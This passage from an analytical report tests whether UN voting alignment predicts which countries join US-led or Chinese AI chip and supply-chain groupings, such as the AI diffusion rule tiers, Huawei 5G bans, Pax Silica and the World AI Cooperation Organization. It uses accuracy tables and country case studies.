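| Forecasting method | Partners it finds | Partners it wrongly names | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody gets free access | 0 of 17 | 0 | 91% |
| Every state above zero gets it | 17 of 17 | 32 | 83% |
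| The 17 highest scorers get it | 6 of 17 | 11 | 89% |

Accuracy here is the share of the 192 UN members other than the United States that each method classifies correctly. The rule that classifies every state scoring above zero as a partner missed no partners, which is a good result for a simple screen. Among the 49 states above zero, however, the scores did not help identify partners. The 17 highest scorers included only six partners (the United Kingdom, France, Canada, Germany, Australia and Italy), about as many as picking 17 of the 49 at random would find.

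The mistakes at the top are large. Israel (0.86), Czechia (0.43) and Poland (0.29) all faced caps, while Japan (0.03), Ireland (0.04) and New Zealand (0.05) did not. Poland and the European Commission objected because the rule treated members of the EU single market differently. A forecaster would have needed to know which governments Washington trusted to prevent chips from being diverted, and which had a role in chip production or close intelligence ties.

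The tiers also reflect an American decision about other countries, not those countries' own choices. Their scores give some indication of whether Washington would regard them as friends, which is slightly easier to predict from votes than whether they would make sacrifices for the United States.

### 5G suppliers

The US campaign to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of 5G mobile networks is the closest precedent for a coalition on chip export controls, because governments had to choose a side and accept the consequences. Published tests of whether UN votes predict which countries banned Huawei are hard to find, but the best-known cases give some idea of what such a test would show.

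Australia excluded Huawei in 2018, the United Kingdom and Sweden in 2020, and Canada in 2022. All four have ideal points above zero, but so does Hungary (0.41), which refused to exclude the company. India (−0.69) left Chinese suppliers out of its 5G trials in 2021, a year after a deadly clash between Indian and Chinese soldiers on their border. Costa Rica (−0.51) adopted a rule in 2023 that excludes suppliers from countries outside a European convention on cybercrime, which shuts out Chinese suppliers. An accuracy figure would mean little for a few chosen examples, but the ideal point scale hardly measures border conflicts or cybercrime treaties.

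The British decision is the most instructive because it changed so fast. In January 2020, Britain allowed Huawei a limited share of its 5G networks. In May, the United States cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology, and in July Britain ordered operators to remove the company's equipment by 2027, citing doubts about the supply of parts. British votes at the UN were much the same in January and July, but the US restrictions had made Huawei a less reliable supplier.

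### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate the supply of minerals, energy, chips and data centres for AI. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists seven founding signatories: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. By August 2026, Pax Silica had 25 signatories, and 35 countries, probably including some of the same ones, had signed a lighter text on access to AI. The Pax Silica declaration is non-binding, so signing it is weaker evidence of commitment than imposing an export control.

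Public lists give 25 countries if they leave out two doubtful cases. The Netherlands takes part as a partner but apparently hasn't signed, and accounts differ on whether Estonia is a signatory or an observer. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announces a separate signature for the EU. This table places the signatories other than the United States by their 2023 scores:

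| Score in 2023 | UN members | Signed | Share | Signatories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0 | 49 | 12 | 24% | Israel, United Kingdom, Germany, Australia, Italy, Sweden, Finland, Portugal, Greece, South Korea, Norway, Japan |
| Between −0.6 and 0 | 42 | 6 | 14% | Argentina, Chile, Panama, Costa Rica, Paraguay, El Salvador |
| Below −0.6, or no score | 101 | 6 | 6% | Singapore, India, Philippines, Kazakhstan, Qatar, United Arab Emirates |

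The share of states that signed falls steadily down the scale, so the score helps predict signatures, but only weakly. Half the signatories are on the Chinese side of the midpoint. A rule that predicts a signature from every state above zero is right for 74 per cent of countries, against 88 per cent for predicting that nobody signs. Giving each country the rate for its band produces a Brier score of 0.103, barely better than the 0.109 from giving every country the overall rate of 12.5 per cent, and that small gain relies on band rates calculated from the same list they are used to predict.

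The results depend more on how one counts the EU's signature than on the choice of model. If it covers all 27 member states, as the EU's signature on the Council of Europe's AI convention did, 45 countries besides the United States have joined. The rule based on zero is then right for 85 per cent of countries, compared with 77 per cent for predicting that nobody signs. But Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Finland and Sweden each signed separately. This suggests that they didn't regard the Commission's signature as their own, so the lower result is fairer.

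Countries joined in a different order than their votes would have suggested. Six of the seven founders scored above zero, so a model fitted to the founders would have predicted that European countries and Canada would join next. Instead, Qatar (−0.82) and the United Arab Emirates (−0.84) signed in January 2026, followed by India (−0.69) in February. Bloomberg's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) describes India's entry as a sign that New Delhi and Washington were repairing relations after a turbulent year. The United Kingdom was a founder, but no other European country joined until Sweden signed in March.

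Those early joiners have become the core of the group. In November 2026 ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, which sets up five working groups on subjects such as supply chains, industrial hubs and the security of technology. The signatories were the first ten countries to sign the original declaration, namely the seven founders, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India. No EU member is among them. Of the 24 partners, five of the 12 with alignment above zero signed, as did four of the 12 below zero, so alignment hardly separated signatories from the rest, while the date of joining separated them perfectly. The invitation list may be part of the reason. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the State Department called the event a "Founders Retreat".

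Washington appears to have chosen founders for what they could supply. A specialist at the National University of Singapore told Fortune (2025) that Japan and South Korea are central to advanced chip manufacturing, Australia has critical minerals, Israel has high-end AI and defence technology, and the United Kingdom helps set standards and shares intelligence. The Gulf states offer cheap energy and large investment funds. Panama, which signed in June 2026, has the canal. In August the State Department invited bids for an AI system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, with awards of up to $50 million each.

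The promised funding is uncertain. Bureaucracy Times found that the public listing for the cargo project gave its total funding as $0, and could not establish how much of a planned $250 million Pax Silica fund the government had committed or spent. Some countries may lose interest if they joined for this money and it does not arrive.

Membership can also create political problems at home. The Philippines (−0.74), an American treaty ally, signed in April 2026 and planned an industrial hub of about 1,600 hectares north of Manila. The Philippine official in charge of the site then said that the United States had asked for American law to apply there and for diplomatic immunity for its staff, and that Manila had refused. The American under secretary who leads the initiative denied seeking immunity. A UN voting record does not show how a government will handle such a dispute.

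Canada and Bangladesh offer a small test of whether alignment predicts who signs next. Canada (0.39) has followed the initiative from the start without signing, and an American envoy invited Bangladesh (−0.78) in August 2026. A forecast based on alignment would have Canada signing well before Bangladesh.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed the agreement founding it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026), bringing the total to 36. Published reports name only some of the first 29. Besides the six listed in the previous section, such as Russia and Brazil, Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia.

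With China, that gives 18 names, of which 16 have a 2023 score. Fifteen of the 16 score below zero, from Brazil at −0.65 to China at −1. About 12 of 16 countries drawn at random would score below zero, so the list leans in the expected direction. However, reporters chose which founders to mention, so the full list could look a little different.

The exception is Georgia (0.10), whose score is probably out of date because it is based on votes from 2023. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024, but its government suspended talks on joining the EU two months later. A forecaster who used recent news instead of the score would have had a better chance of predicting the signature in Shanghai.

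The two groups differ in how closely they resemble technology blocs. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Nothing in that description excludes rivals, so by a strict definition the organisation may not be a technology bloc. Pax Silica comes closer because its members coordinate supply and try to stop sensitive technology from reaching others, although the San Francisco text doesn't name China. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle".

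The circle is not yet exclusive in practice. Kazakhstan has signed both agreements, and by some accounts so has Singapore. Kazakhstan's dual membership makes sense because it borders both China and Russia and has minerals that American firms want. A single scale from Beijing to Washington can give it only one position (−0.76), and any rule that assigns each country to one bloc will misclassify it.

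### Votes against dependence

UN data are a reasonable starting point for a forecaster with no other information about 192 countries. The scores cover nearly every country and predate Pax Silica, and a modeller who uses them as published can't adjust them to fit the outcome. They rank countries in roughly the right order for Pax Silica. They also put all of the diffusion rule's partners on the correct side of zero and nearly all the known members of China's organisation on the other side.

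The states that the voting rule misclassified suggest that other factors matter, and security ties are the easiest to test. The United States has 31 NATO allies and defence treaties with Australia, Japan, the Philippines, South Korea and Thailand. A rule predicting that these 36 states would sign the Pax Silica declaration correctly identifies 12 of the 24 signatories, the same number as the voting rule, but with 24 false alarms instead of 37. Its accuracy is 81 per cent. Both rules miss India, the Gulf states, Singapore, Kazakhstan and the six Latin American signatories.

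Access to chips explains some of those cases. The Emirati company G42 removed Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 Washington approved large sales of Nvidia chips to G42, and the United Arab Emirates signed the Pax Silica declaration two months later. BowerGroupAsia's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies* predicts that members will gain advanced chips and some relief from export controls. Access to chips can't be the whole explanation, because Washington approved the same quantity for a Saudi company on the same day as G42's, and Saudi Arabia is not on the list of signatories.

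Supply-based explanations, unlike voting scores, are easy to fit after a country has joined, because almost any country has something an AI supply chain needs, whether minerals, ports, power or capital. Indonesia's nickel would explain membership as well as Chile's copper does, yet Chile signed the American declaration and Indonesia signed the Chinese agreement. A fair comparison would require scoring every country's dependence on American chips, capital and military protection before the next group of countries signs, then testing whether those scores improve on predictions from votes alone. No published study appears to have done this for chip controls or for either group.

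A single accuracy figure would also hide which countries matter. The Netherlands scores 0.23, below Albania's 0.24, and takes part in Pax Silica without having signed the declaration, but it controls exports of machines that no other country can supply. In June 2026, Dutch officials and companies were still arguing over whether further restrictions on sales to China would hurt ASML. The outcome will affect Chinese chipmaking more than ten further signatures on the declaration would.
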